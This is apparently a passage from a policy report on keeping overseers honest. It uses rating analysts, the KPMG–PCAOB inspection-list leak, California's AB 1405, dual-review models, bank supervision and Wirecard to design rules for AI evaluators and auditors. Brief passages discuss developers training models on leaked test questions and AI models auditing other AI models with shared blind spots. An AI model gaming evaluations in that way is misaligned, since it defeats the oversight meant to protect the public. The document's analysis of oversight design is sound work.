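Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence for both hypotheses at one rating agency, Moody's. She followed 245 analysts who rated 24,406 complex securities issued from 2000 to 2009, and measured their accuracy by how far a separate Moody's team later had to correct the ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78 per cent more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation,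 accuracy improved by 38 to 44 per cent, which suggests that analysts worked harder when they had a better chance of getting a good job.

Kempf found that optimism about a particular bank's securities raised a Moody's analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, but general optimism did not help analysts get hired. According to ProMarket, a publication on economics and regulation, Kempf also found that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's.

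### Why the studies disagree

The patent and SEC results differ because the patent study compared an examiner's treatment of her future employer with her treatment of other firms, while the main SEC results compare lawyers' overall toughness, often in cases where the future employer had no part. An SEC lawyer could have been tough in general and still have been lenient toward one firm. The type of employer does not explain the difference, because nearly all the examiners who left joined law firms, as the SEC lawyers did.

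How visible the work is probably matters too. The SEC's charges and damages are public, and its lawyers usually work on cases together, so a weak result can hurt a lawyer's reputation. A patent examiner, by contrast, decides many obscure applications, and her supervisor's approval is mostly a formality. The cover sheet of her decision shows her name and the law firm's, so the firm can see who decided in its favor, but few other people will read the file.

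An AI evaluator who publishes the discovery of a serious fault can build a reputation across the industry, but if she decides not to pursue an odd result, only she and perhaps the developer will know. The prospect of a job may therefore improve her public research while weakening her private judgement about the developer she hopes to join. No study has tested this on AI evaluators.

### How KPMG got its regulator's inspection list

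A former overseer can also bring inside knowledge to her new employer. The largest known case in auditing involved KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, and the PCAOB, the board that inspects audits of American companies. KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), which describes most of what happened.

In September 2014 the board reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient, or 46 per cent, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the board who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG. Before leaving the board in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them.

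On Sweet's first day at KPMG, his new colleagues took him to lunch and asked about the inspections. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, who ran the office responsible for audit quality, told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within days, Thomas Whittle, Sweet's manager, asked for the list and forwarded it to Middendorf. KPMG had already locked most of the 2015 audit files, so it used the list mainly to prepare staff for inspectors' questions. Sweet also passed the board's selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict future inspections.

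Sweet then pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the board. While she still worked at the board, he asked her for a confidential document. Holder had withdrawn from KPMG matters so that she could apply for a job at the firm, according to SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*, but she gave Sweet the notes. She joined KPMG in August 2015. Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, later gave Holder confidential information after learning that the board would not promote him.

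In 2016 KPMG staff used the new list to review and revise files for audits the firm had already signed off, and its inspection results improved substantially. They obtained the list again in 2017, but colleagues told the firm's leaders before anyone changed the files. By the end of May, KPMG had parted with the five employees at the centre of the scheme.

KPMG's managers wanted better inspection results, while Sweet wanted to please his new employer. *SEC Probe Finds KPMG Auditors Cheating on Training Exams* (Gaetano, 2019) describes the leaks as an exchange for jobs. That description fits Holder better than Wada, who also had a grievance.

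### The convictions that did not last

A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Sweet, Whittle and another KPMG partner, David Britt, pleaded guilty.

In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in an unrelated case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of a planned regulation was not government property under the fraud law. According to the law firm King & Spalding, prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were property either. In December 2023 the appeals court returned the case so that the government could drop the charges, and by February 2024 a district judge had thrown out both men's convictions. Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions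 Thrown Out* reports that Holder, Sweet, Whittle and Britt also had their convictions overturned. Holder's included a conspiracy charge that the 2022 ruling had not affected.

The civil penalties remained in place. KPMG paid $50m, which also covered a separate scandal in which its auditors cheated on training exams, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. In April 2022 the PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. It was the largest penalty the board had ever imposed on an individual in a settled case.

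The charges failed because a general fraud law did not cover the misuse of a regulator's plans, not because the courts found that the leak was harmless or had not happened. A legislature setting up an AI overseer could avoid this problem by making it a specific offence to leak or use confidential test plans.

Such leaks could do more damage in AI than in accounting. A developer that obtained an evaluator's hidden test questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer. A cooling-off period might have kept Sweet away from KPMG until his list was out of date, but it would not have stopped Wada, who was still at the board. An AI overseer would also need to log who opens its test files, cut off an employee's access when she starts job talks, and, when she leaves, replace the tests she knew.

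### California's AB 1405

California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposed limits on job moves specifically for AI auditors. The early 2025 version would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. Amendments then added a bar on auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) states that both bars are meant to prevent "possible collusion". Industry groups opposed the bill, including the Business Software Alliance, which argued that AI auditing was too immature for such requirements.

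In August 2025, a Senate committee held back AB 1405 (FastDemocracy, *AB 1405*, 2025). The legislature revived it in 2026, and it became law on 9 September.

The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while they take part in its audit. It sets no waiting period afterward, so they may start job talks the day after the audit ends.

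The law kept a narrower version of the other bar, although its official summary omits it. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, while working for the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or materially participated in it. A former safety engineer could not audit the safety tests she had run, but a former salesperson probably could. The law also forbids auditors to check their own work, or to accept an audit if any interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.

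The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits the law covers. The agency may investigate complaints, and any violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

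Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Such standards need someone to enforce them, because KPMG's staff were also bound by a professional code that required integrity, and it did not prevent the misconduct there.

The agency can adopt further independence standards, so it might be able to restore a waiting period before auditors can work for a developer they audited. But accountants are exempt from all the listed independence rules, so the new standard might not apply to them. Large accounting firms could then offer staff an easier move to a job at a developer than specialist AI auditors could.

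### Strict rules when few people have the skills

Restrictions on job moves can deter the people an overseer most needs. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone do not justify a cooling-off period, because examiners who could not later use their skills in private practice might never join the patent office. Kempf expects a broad ban to give analysts less reason to work hard, and suggests that a ban limited to companies an analyst has recently rated would do less harm.

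There is some evidence that experts move to jobs the rules don't cover. According to the Cato Institute, among star analysts who left Wall Street investment banks, the share who went to investors such as hedge funds rose from 24.1 per cent before reforms to limit analysts' conflicts of interest to 31.1 per cent afterwards. The reforms may not explain the whole increase, since hedge funds had their own reasons to recruit.

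In AI, the same few companies train many of the experts and build the models that need checking. In 2026 a former Anthropic researcher briefly headed CAISI, the American testing centre. A strict ban on hiring recent industry employees would rule out such an appointment. A milder rule could require the head to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a deputy would have to do much of the job. Even then, the head could be too harsh on Anthropic's competitors. The appointment was too short to show whether these problems would have arisen.

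The SEC study is mildly reassuring about overseers who come from industry. In a smaller set of 195 observations, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. But most of those lawyers had not worked for the companies they were now prosecuting, whereas a former employee of an AI developer may still own shares in that developer.

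### Cooling-off periods, divestment and pay

Divestment, which means selling shares in the companies one oversees, removes a direct financial interest. If an evaluator holds $2m of a developer's shares and an honest but harsh report would cut their price by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000 by publishing it. Shares in a rival would tempt her to be too harsh instead, so she should have to sell those too. The rule should also cover shares she is due to receive later. Divestment does not remove the incentive to please a developer that might later hire her.

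Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator would earn $800,000 a year more at a developer than at her institute, or $3.2m more over the four years she would stay. If a lenient report raises her chance of getting the job from 20 to 50 per cent, it is worth an expected $960,000 to her. The table shows how different rules would change that figure.

| Rule | Value of leniency to the evaluator |
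|---|---|
| No rule | $960,000 |
| She must sell her shares | $960,000 |
| She must wait a year before joining | $648,000 |
| The institute pays her $200,000 a year more | $720,000 |
| She loses $500,000 of deferred pay if she joins | $810,000 |
| The wait, the pay rise and the deferred pay together | About $374,000 |

The figure for the one-year wait assumes that the delay makes the job worth 10 per cent less to her and that the developer has a one-in-four chance of losing interest. The wait also leaves honest staff worse off, because an evaluator who never softens a report still has a 20 per cent chance of the job, and the wait reduces the value of that chance by $208,000. The institute may have to raise salaries to compensate them.

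Cooling-off rules also vary in what they forbid. POGO, an American watchdog group, notes that a former senior SEC official may not appear before the agency on a client's behalf for a year, but may advise new colleagues behind the scenes. Such a rule limits the use of old contacts without delaying the new job, so it would barely reduce what the official in the example gains from being lenient.

Higher public pay helps with recruitment as well as honesty, but matching developers' salaries would be very expensive. Deferred pay works like Becker and Stigler's bond, and it can depend on the quality of an evaluator's work as well as the job she takes next. If she also lost it when a later check found that she had softened a report, it would deter leniency towards developers she didn't want to work for. Deferred pay would need clear forfeiture rules, since New Jersey's pension boards have shown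 how easily such penalties lapse.

The evidence favours a narrow restriction over a broad one. An AI institute could bar an evaluator for a year from joining any developer she had personally tested, while continuing to pay her public salary. She would have to report job talks at once and hand over her current work on that developer. American rating agencies already have to review the past work of analysts who leave for companies they rated. An institute could similarly have another team rerun a sample of the tests from a departing evaluator's last year, the period when the analysts Kempf studied did their worst work on future employers.

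If an institute rotated its evaluators through all five developers in the earlier example, even a narrow rule would soon bar them from the whole frontier industry. The institute could avoid this by rotating each evaluator between only two or three developers, so that she could still join the others without waiting.

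## Two reviewers with separate or opposed duties

Rules on appointment, rotation and later jobs are meant to keep a single overseer honest. Dual review adds a second overseer, who examines the same case and reports separately. The second may find a fault that the first missed, and the first may hesitate to hide a fault that the second could report. But the two can make the same mistake or agree to keep quiet, and each may do less work because the other is reviewing the same case.

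### Four forms of dual review

| Form | What the second reviewer does | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated review | Examines the same question from scratch | Two teams separately test whether a model helps people make weapons |
| Split review | Examines a different part of the case | One team tests the model and another inspects the developer's security |
| Appointed critic | Looks for reasons to refuse approval | One team builds the case for release and another the case against |
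| Review of the reviewer | Checks the first reviewer's work | An inspector reruns a sample of an auditor's tests |

Many systems combine these forms. Gujarat's backchecks, for example, repeated pollution readings to check the auditor. The differences still matter because each form guards against different failures. If two teams split a case and each reviews only its own part, nobody checks anything twice, so the split does nothing to catch an honest mistake.

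### Making each reviewer a threat to the other

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) shows how a principal can use two supervisors who would both take a bribe. The principal sends them to examine the same agent at the same time. Each sees the truth and holds proof of it. If one reports a fault and the other hides it, the proof shows who lied, and she rewards the honest supervisor and punishes the liar.

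In this invented example, a developer would lose $10m if either reviewer reported a fault. It needs both to stay silent, so if it pays them equally, it can offer each at most $5m. The principal sets the reward and the penalty at $6m each. The table shows what each reviewer gains on top of her salary.

| | Second reviewer reports the fault | Second reviewer hides it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer reports the fault** | Both get nothing extra | First gains $6m; second loses $1m |
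| **First reviewer hides it** | First loses $1m; second gains $6m | Both gain $5m |

Each reviewer does better by reporting the fault, whatever she expects the other to do. In general, this requires a penalty at least as large as the bribe and a reward larger than the bribe. Both reviewers then report the fault, so the principal pays only for the second reviewer's time and never has to pay the reward. A lone overseer might need a reward for every adverse finding to have a reason to report honestly.

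If the reviewers could agree to hide the fault, each would get $5m instead of nothing. Kofman and Lawarrée therefore assume that the two cannot communicate, and they note that collusion is more likely when the same people meet repeatedly. If the developer and both reviewers can make a deal that all three will keep, the second reviewer adds nothing. The principal can't solve this by offering a reward above $10m, because the developer and a reviewer could then stage an exposure and share the surplus.

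Imposing a large enough penalty is another practical problem. The evaluator in the earlier $50m example had a job worth $3m to lose, but the penalty needed here is $5m. The principal would have to punish her firm as well, or threaten prosecution.

Two full reviews are also expensive, so a principal might prefer to send the second reviewer rarely and rely on a large penalty. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this can fail no matter how large the penalty is. If every reviewer expects the others to take bribes, none expects to be exposed, so the penalty has no effect.

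Their remedy is to sometimes tell the second reviewer that she is second. If she sees the fault, she then knows that the first reviewer hid it and that she will get the reward for reporting it. She would want a bribe at least as large as that reward, which the developer cannot profitably pay after bribing the first reviewer, so the first reviewer faces a real risk of exposure. In the $10m example, the principal could send a second reviewer half the time and tell half of those reviewers their position. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a $9m reward would then prevent collusion if the penalty were worse for a reviewer than losing $21m. Sending fewer reviewers saves on salaries but requires a penalty several times harsher.

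### Splitting the evidence between regulators

Regulators can also restrain one another when they hold different evidence. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that dividing monitoring among several regulators can limit each one's power to help a firm at the public's expense. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) gives a simple version of the argument.

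Suppose a model has a fault, and each of two tests has an independent 50 per cent chance of producing proof. A regulator who finds proof would need $1m to turn down the developer's offer. If one regulator runs both tests, she finds proof 75 per cent of the time and the public must pay her $1m each time, or $750,000 on average. If two regulators run one test each, the public can pay $1m only when one of them alone finds proof. That happens half the time, so the average falls to $500,000. The public saves money because a regulator can't sell her silence if the other one has already reported the fault.

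The saving disappears if the regulators learn each other's results before they approach the developer, because they can then coordinate their demands. Laffont also warns against letting two bodies supervise each other, since they can easily trade favours.

In the model, for a given overall chance of finding a fault, the saving grows as the regulators' findings become more alike. If both always find the same thing, neither can sell its silence, because the other could still report the fault. But then the second regulator never finds anything the first missed. Two reviewers therefore deter collusion best when they see the same evidence, but they catch more mistakes if they look for them in different ways. An AI regulator could get some of both benefits by giving two teams the same AI model and logs but making them design their own tests.

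Governments can also divide oversight by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares using one monitor both before and after an accident with using a different monitor for each stage. A single monitor deals with the firm for longer, so the firm can spread its side payments over more occasions. A separate investigator may uncover a deal between the firm and the first monitor, along with the firm's carelessness. Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety rules, ran airports and investigated crashes, until the government gave the investigations to an independent board. On this reasoning, an evaluator who cleared an AI model should not help investigate harm the model later causes.

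### Why opposed advocates may find more

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study effort rather than bribery. They ask why courts and governments often hear from people who each argue one side, instead of hiring a neutral person to find the truth. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain and extend their argument.

Suppose a regulator can widen a model's release, restrict it, or leave it unchanged. Evidence on only one side justifies a change, but evidence on both sides cancels out. The regulator can tie an investigator's pay only to the final decision, because a court could not verify how good her evidence was. Searching for evidence on either side costs the investigator $50,000 and succeeds half the time.

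A neutral investigator who gets $200,000 for any change has no reason to search for evidence on both sides. Once she has found evidence for restricting the release, she is certain to get the reward if she stops. Searching for evidence on the other side costs her another $50,000 and gives her an even chance of losing the reward. Paying her when nothing changes creates a different problem, because she might then collect the money without searching.

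Two advocates do not face this conflict. Each gets $200,000 if the decision goes her way, which happens when she finds evidence and her opponent does not. The chance of this is one in four, so her average reward is $50,000, which just covers her costs.

Beniers and colleagues allow each search to take longer. If one advocate finds evidence early, the best her opponent can hope for is a stalemate. The regulator must then pay for stalemates to keep the opponent working, and advocates can sometimes collect that money without finding anything. Having the advocates search in turn is cheaper, because the regulator can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. Many European budgets follow this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, searching in turn delays the decision or shortens the search.

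These results come from models, not from evidence about real advocates, and the models assume that nobody can hide or forge what she finds. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts who can hide unfavourable results and a decision-maker who cannot promise payments tied to the outcome. One expert's research can then discourage another's, and the decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two who have opposite biases. Cross-examination is not a reliable remedy, because without safeguards it can give both sides less reason to gather evidence, as *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* describes.

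AI developers already pay people to argue for release, so a regulator would gain most by paying a critic to argue against it. As with any reward for adverse findings, the regulator should pay only for faults that another team can reproduce.

### When both reviewers miss the same fault

Two honest and diligent reviewers may still share a blind spot. If each misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

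**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss the fault, and the second is the extra risk from their similarity. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults, two independent reviewers both miss 4 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12 per cent. The second reviewer then catches 40 per cent of the faults the first one missed, instead of 80 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 she catches none of them.

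Hiring more reviewers with the same blind spots helps little. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n reviewers whose errors have correlation ρ give as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can match more than two.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other or having the same employer. Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some problems are harder than others, and most people get the hard ones wrong.

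### Grading the independence of AI auditors

The risk of shared mistakes is especially high when one AI model audits another, because both may come from the same developer or have learned from similar data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading such audits from 0 to 3 on control, evidence and "substrate", which covers the underlying model and its tools, safeguards and hosting. The table simplifies these grades.

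| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records that reveal later changes |
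| 3 | Someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it | No component that learned from data | Records from secure hardware that proves which code produced them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit gets 0 if the auditor runs the developer's own model on the developer's own account of events, even if a government appoints the auditor. An auditor that won't disclose which model it uses gets at most 1 for that part. AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person must sign the opinion.

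Using models from different companies makes reviewers only partly independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only as much information as about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure for audits could differ. For the highest grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also want fixed checks that anyone can rerun, such as a program that matches invoices to orders.

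They also calculated how much each kind of independence might improve an audit. In their worst case, an outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family on tamper-evident records finds and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults that the audited system missed. An internal team with a different model and better-protected records finds and reports 51.6 per cent. On these figures, changing the model matters far more than changing who runs the audit.

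But these results come from assumed values, not from tests of real auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm paid by the company it audits reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is optimistic. Under the state's old system, auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that were really over the limit, although some may have measured nothing and so found no faults to report. The calculation may therefore understate the value of changing who pays the auditor.

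Taking the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade stops an auditor from making up for a conflict of interest with excellent records, but it also hides large differences between audits with the same overall grade. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 range from useless to catching about half of the faults. A regulator should therefore publish all three grades.

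### American banks with two supervisors

Bank supervision in the United States comes close to an experiment with two official reviewers. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule largely determines which supervisor examines a bank next, researchers can compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank without worrying that weak banks have chosen lenient supervisors.

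*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) covers these ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervisors.

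States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures. The gap in leniency also predicted trouble at individual banks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, especially unemployment, and to shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no evidence that state examiners were seeking jobs in banking. Their 2012 draft had named capture by the industry as part of the explanation.

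Before the alternating system began, federal and state supervisors both examined a bank in each period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the supervisors began taking turns. Alternation spared banks a second examination but gave them periods without the stricter supervisor.

State regulators rejected the study's conclusions. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), pointed out in response to the early draft that state and federal examiners discuss their findings with each other and often agree on ratings, whichever agency leads. It also objected to the assumption that the harsher rating must be correct, arguing that state examiners may understand local conditions better.

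The first objection describes the process fairly, but it does not easily explain the results. Coordination should make the two agencies' ratings more alike, but Agarwal and colleagues still found a large gap. The second objection is stronger, because nobody can observe a bank's true condition when it is examined. However, if state examiners had mostly been right, their leniency should not have predicted later failures.

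The study gives a reason to prefer simultaneous reviews to alternating ones when a mistake would be very harmful. If an AI regulator alternates reviewers to save money, it could at least require both to agree before one reverses the other's adverse finding.

### Joint audits in France and Denmark

In a joint audit, two firms divide the work on a company's accounts, review each other's part and sign a single report. France has long required joint audits for companies that publish consolidated accounts, which combine the figures for a group of companies. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies but dropped it in 2005.

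In 2009, Jere Francis, Chrystelle Richard and Ann Vanstraelen compared pairs of auditors in France. Companies with two of the large international audit firms were the least likely to have accounting adjustments that raised their reported profits, and companies with none were the most likely. The study does not show that two auditors are better than one, because every company had two and chose the pair itself.

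Denmark's change allows a more direct comparison. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen reported in 2017 that joint audits cost more but found no clear difference in audit quality. They had to infer quality from accounting adjustments, as most researchers who study auditor rotation do, so they may have missed a modest benefit. Still, the Danish evidence gives little support for paying two firms to produce one report.

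Free-riding may explain the disappointing result. Mingcherng Deng and colleagues showed in a 2014 model that pairing a large audit firm with a small one can make an audit worse, because one firm may rely on the other's effort. A single joint opinion makes free-riding harder to detect, since readers cannot see which firm found what.

### Wirecard and the two German watchdogs

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the DAX, the country's leading share index. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not confirm that €1.9bn in cash existed. It filed for insolvency a week later.

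Two bodies were supposed to enforce Germany's accounting rules. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined companies' accounts first. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could ask the panel to open an examination. BaFin could normally take over only if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work.

In January 2019 the Financial Times began a series of reports on suspected accounting fraud in Wirecard's Asian business. BaFin asked the panel to examine the accounts in February. It also banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists over suspected market manipulation. The panel had not finished its examination when Wirecard collapsed, 16 months after BaFin's request.

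Each body could leave the matter to the other. BaFin could say that the panel was examining the accounts, and the panel could say that it lacked the powers to investigate a fraud. Meanwhile, investors may have been reassured that two bodies were watching the company.

The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to find out what had gone wrong. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found weaknesses in how the two bodies monitored Wirecard and how the panel examined it. The two bodies also disagreed about who was responsible for dealing with suspected fraud. Strict confidentiality rules may have stopped them from sharing relevant information, and even teams within BaFin sometimes failed to coordinate, according to EU Reporter.

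ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* notes that the review judged both bodies to have enough skilled staff, so a shortage of people was not the main problem. But the review questioned BaFin's independence from the finance ministry, because BaFin sent the ministry frequent and detailed reports on Wirecard, sometimes before taking action. These reports created a risk of political influence, though they do not prove that the ministry interfered.

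BaFin's staff had also been trading in Wirecard, which accounted for 2.4 per cent of the private trades they reported in the first half of 2020, up from 1.7 per cent in 2019. ESMA found that BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings, which cast doubt on its controls over conflicts of interest. In January 2021 BaFin reported one employee to prosecutors for suspected insider trading. The employee had sold investments linked to Wirecard's shares on 17 June 2020, the day before the company's announcement. None of this shows that staff protected Wirecard to make money, but a divestment rule would have removed the temptation.

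BETTER FINANCE (2020), a group that represents investors, welcomed the review but criticised ESMA for not examining how BaFin had handled the newspaper's warnings. The omission is serious because the journalists had in effect acted as a third reviewer, and BaFin treated them as suspects.

Germany responded by ending the two-stage system. Since 2022 BaFin alone has enforced the accounting rules, with stronger powers to investigate. It can no longer leave suspicious accounts to the panel, but Germany also gave up any benefit from a second official opinion.

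### Rules against free-riding

Free-riding can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer even without collusion. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults, but two reviewers relax because the other is there and each miss 45 per cent. Even if their mistakes are independent, together they miss about 20 per cent, so they catch about as many faults as one careful reviewer would.

Each reviewer should therefore submit a signed finding before seeing the other's, and the regulator should keep both. Unlike the single report of a joint audit, separate findings make copying harder and show later which reviewer missed what. The reviewers should compare their evidence and explain any disagreement only after both have submitted their findings. They will need a clear legal right to share confidential information at that stage, which BaFin and the panel lacked.

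Each question also needs one reviewer who is responsible for answering it. A regulator could require one team to decide by a deadline whether a developer hid test results, even if another team is looking at related records. The second reviewer must be able to act alone if the first does nothing. Agarwal and colleagues open their study with Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail. A congressional investigation blamed delays in that case on inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies. CSBS replied that one of the agencies had only backup authority, which that agency's own board had severely limited. On either account, the second agency did not make up for the failings of the first.

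Planted faults can show whether a pair of reviewers is working, just as they can for a single monitor. Rewarding a reviewer for finding a confirmed fault that the other missed would also discourage free-riding. The regulator should choose the pairs at random and never let two firms review each other's work.

Finally, the law must settle what happens when the reviewers disagree. Laffont describes how Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared requiring both reviewers to approve a project with letting either one approve it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

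| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 90% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 81% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 99% |

A second reviewer can thus make the system less safe than a single one if a developer needs only one approval. Requiring both approvals is safer, but it blocks more safe models. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring both approvals is better than accepting either when the harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than about five times the benefit from releasing a safe one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily meet that condition. For a minor update to a translation tool, the second approval would mostly add delay.

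## Publication duties and protection for whistleblowers

A second reviewer exposes a dishonest first reviewer only to the people who receive both reports. If those people are a regulator's senior staff, and they also want to keep the matter quiet, they may never disclose the disagreement. Publication means that journalists, researchers, customers and competing auditors could notice it too. But publication can also make an overseer's judgement worse, depending on what she has to publish.

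### Four things an overseer can disclose

An overseer can publish her conflicts of interest, methods and findings, and how often she has been right. Each disclosure exposes a different kind of self-interest, but it matters only if the right people read it.

| What she publishes | What it can expose | Who has to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest, such as fees, shares and job talks | A reason to please the developer | Someone who can replace her |
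| Methods, such as test designs, sample sizes and pass marks | Saved effort, or tests chosen because they are easy to pass | Specialists who could repeat the tests |
| Findings | A fault that she or her superiors would prefer to bury | Customers, regulators and courts that can act on it |
| Record of being right | Lasting leniency or severity, whatever the cause | Whoever appoints overseers |

Laws on AI audits, such as the one in Illinois, mostly deal with conflicts of interest and findings. Records of how often an auditor was right are rare because somebody has to establish the truth independently, but they are probably the most useful of the four. They let readers see that an auditor's findings are repeatedly milder than the truth, without having to guess at her motives. In Gujarat, the colleges' backchecks produced such a record within weeks. Building one for AI evaluators could take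 years of incident reports, and a fair comparison would have to allow for some evaluators testing riskier models than others.

### When visible verdicts encourage conformity

Andrea Prat's 2005 paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* distinguishes between observing an agent's actions and observing their consequences. In Prat's model, the agent has private information about the right decision and wants to look competent. If the principal sees only the consequences, the agent looks competent by being right. But if the principal also sees the action, the agent may ignore her own information and do what people expect a competent agent to do.

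Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of new AI models are dangerous. Half of all evaluators are skilled and always right, the other half are right 70 per cent of the time, and no evaluator knows which kind she is. If an evaluator's test indicates danger, there is a 65 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, so the public would want to know the result.

But skilled evaluators find danger in 25 per cent of models and unskilled ones in 40 per cent, because the unskilled raise more false alarms. If readers see only an evaluator's verdict and assume it matches what she found, "dangerous" lowers their estimate of the chance that she is skilled from 50 to 38 per cent, while "safe" raises it to 56 per cent. An evaluator who cares about her reputation will therefore report "safe". If readers instead learned only whether she had been right, a correct verdict would raise the estimate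 to 59 per cent and a wrong one would cut it to zero, so she would do better to report her test result.

If every evaluator conforms, the verdicts no longer help anyone judge the models or the evaluators. This danger is serious for AI because readers see the verdicts immediately but may never see the consequences.

The committee that sets American interest rates provides some evidence of this effect. In 1993 its members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. In a 2018 study, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat compared the committee's debates before and after this change. They found signs of more conformity but also of better preparation, and judged that the gain from preparation was larger. So the drawback of publication described in the theory is real, but it doesn't always outweigh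 the benefits.

### Disclosing a conflict can worsen the advice

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest in a 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants acting as estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high guesses.

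Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. Their guesses were still about $1.30 higher than those of estimators who didn't know. They also earned less money, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggested that an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount what she says, or may feel that the warning entitles her to put her own interests first. An evaluator who discloses her developer clients at the end of a report could react in either way.

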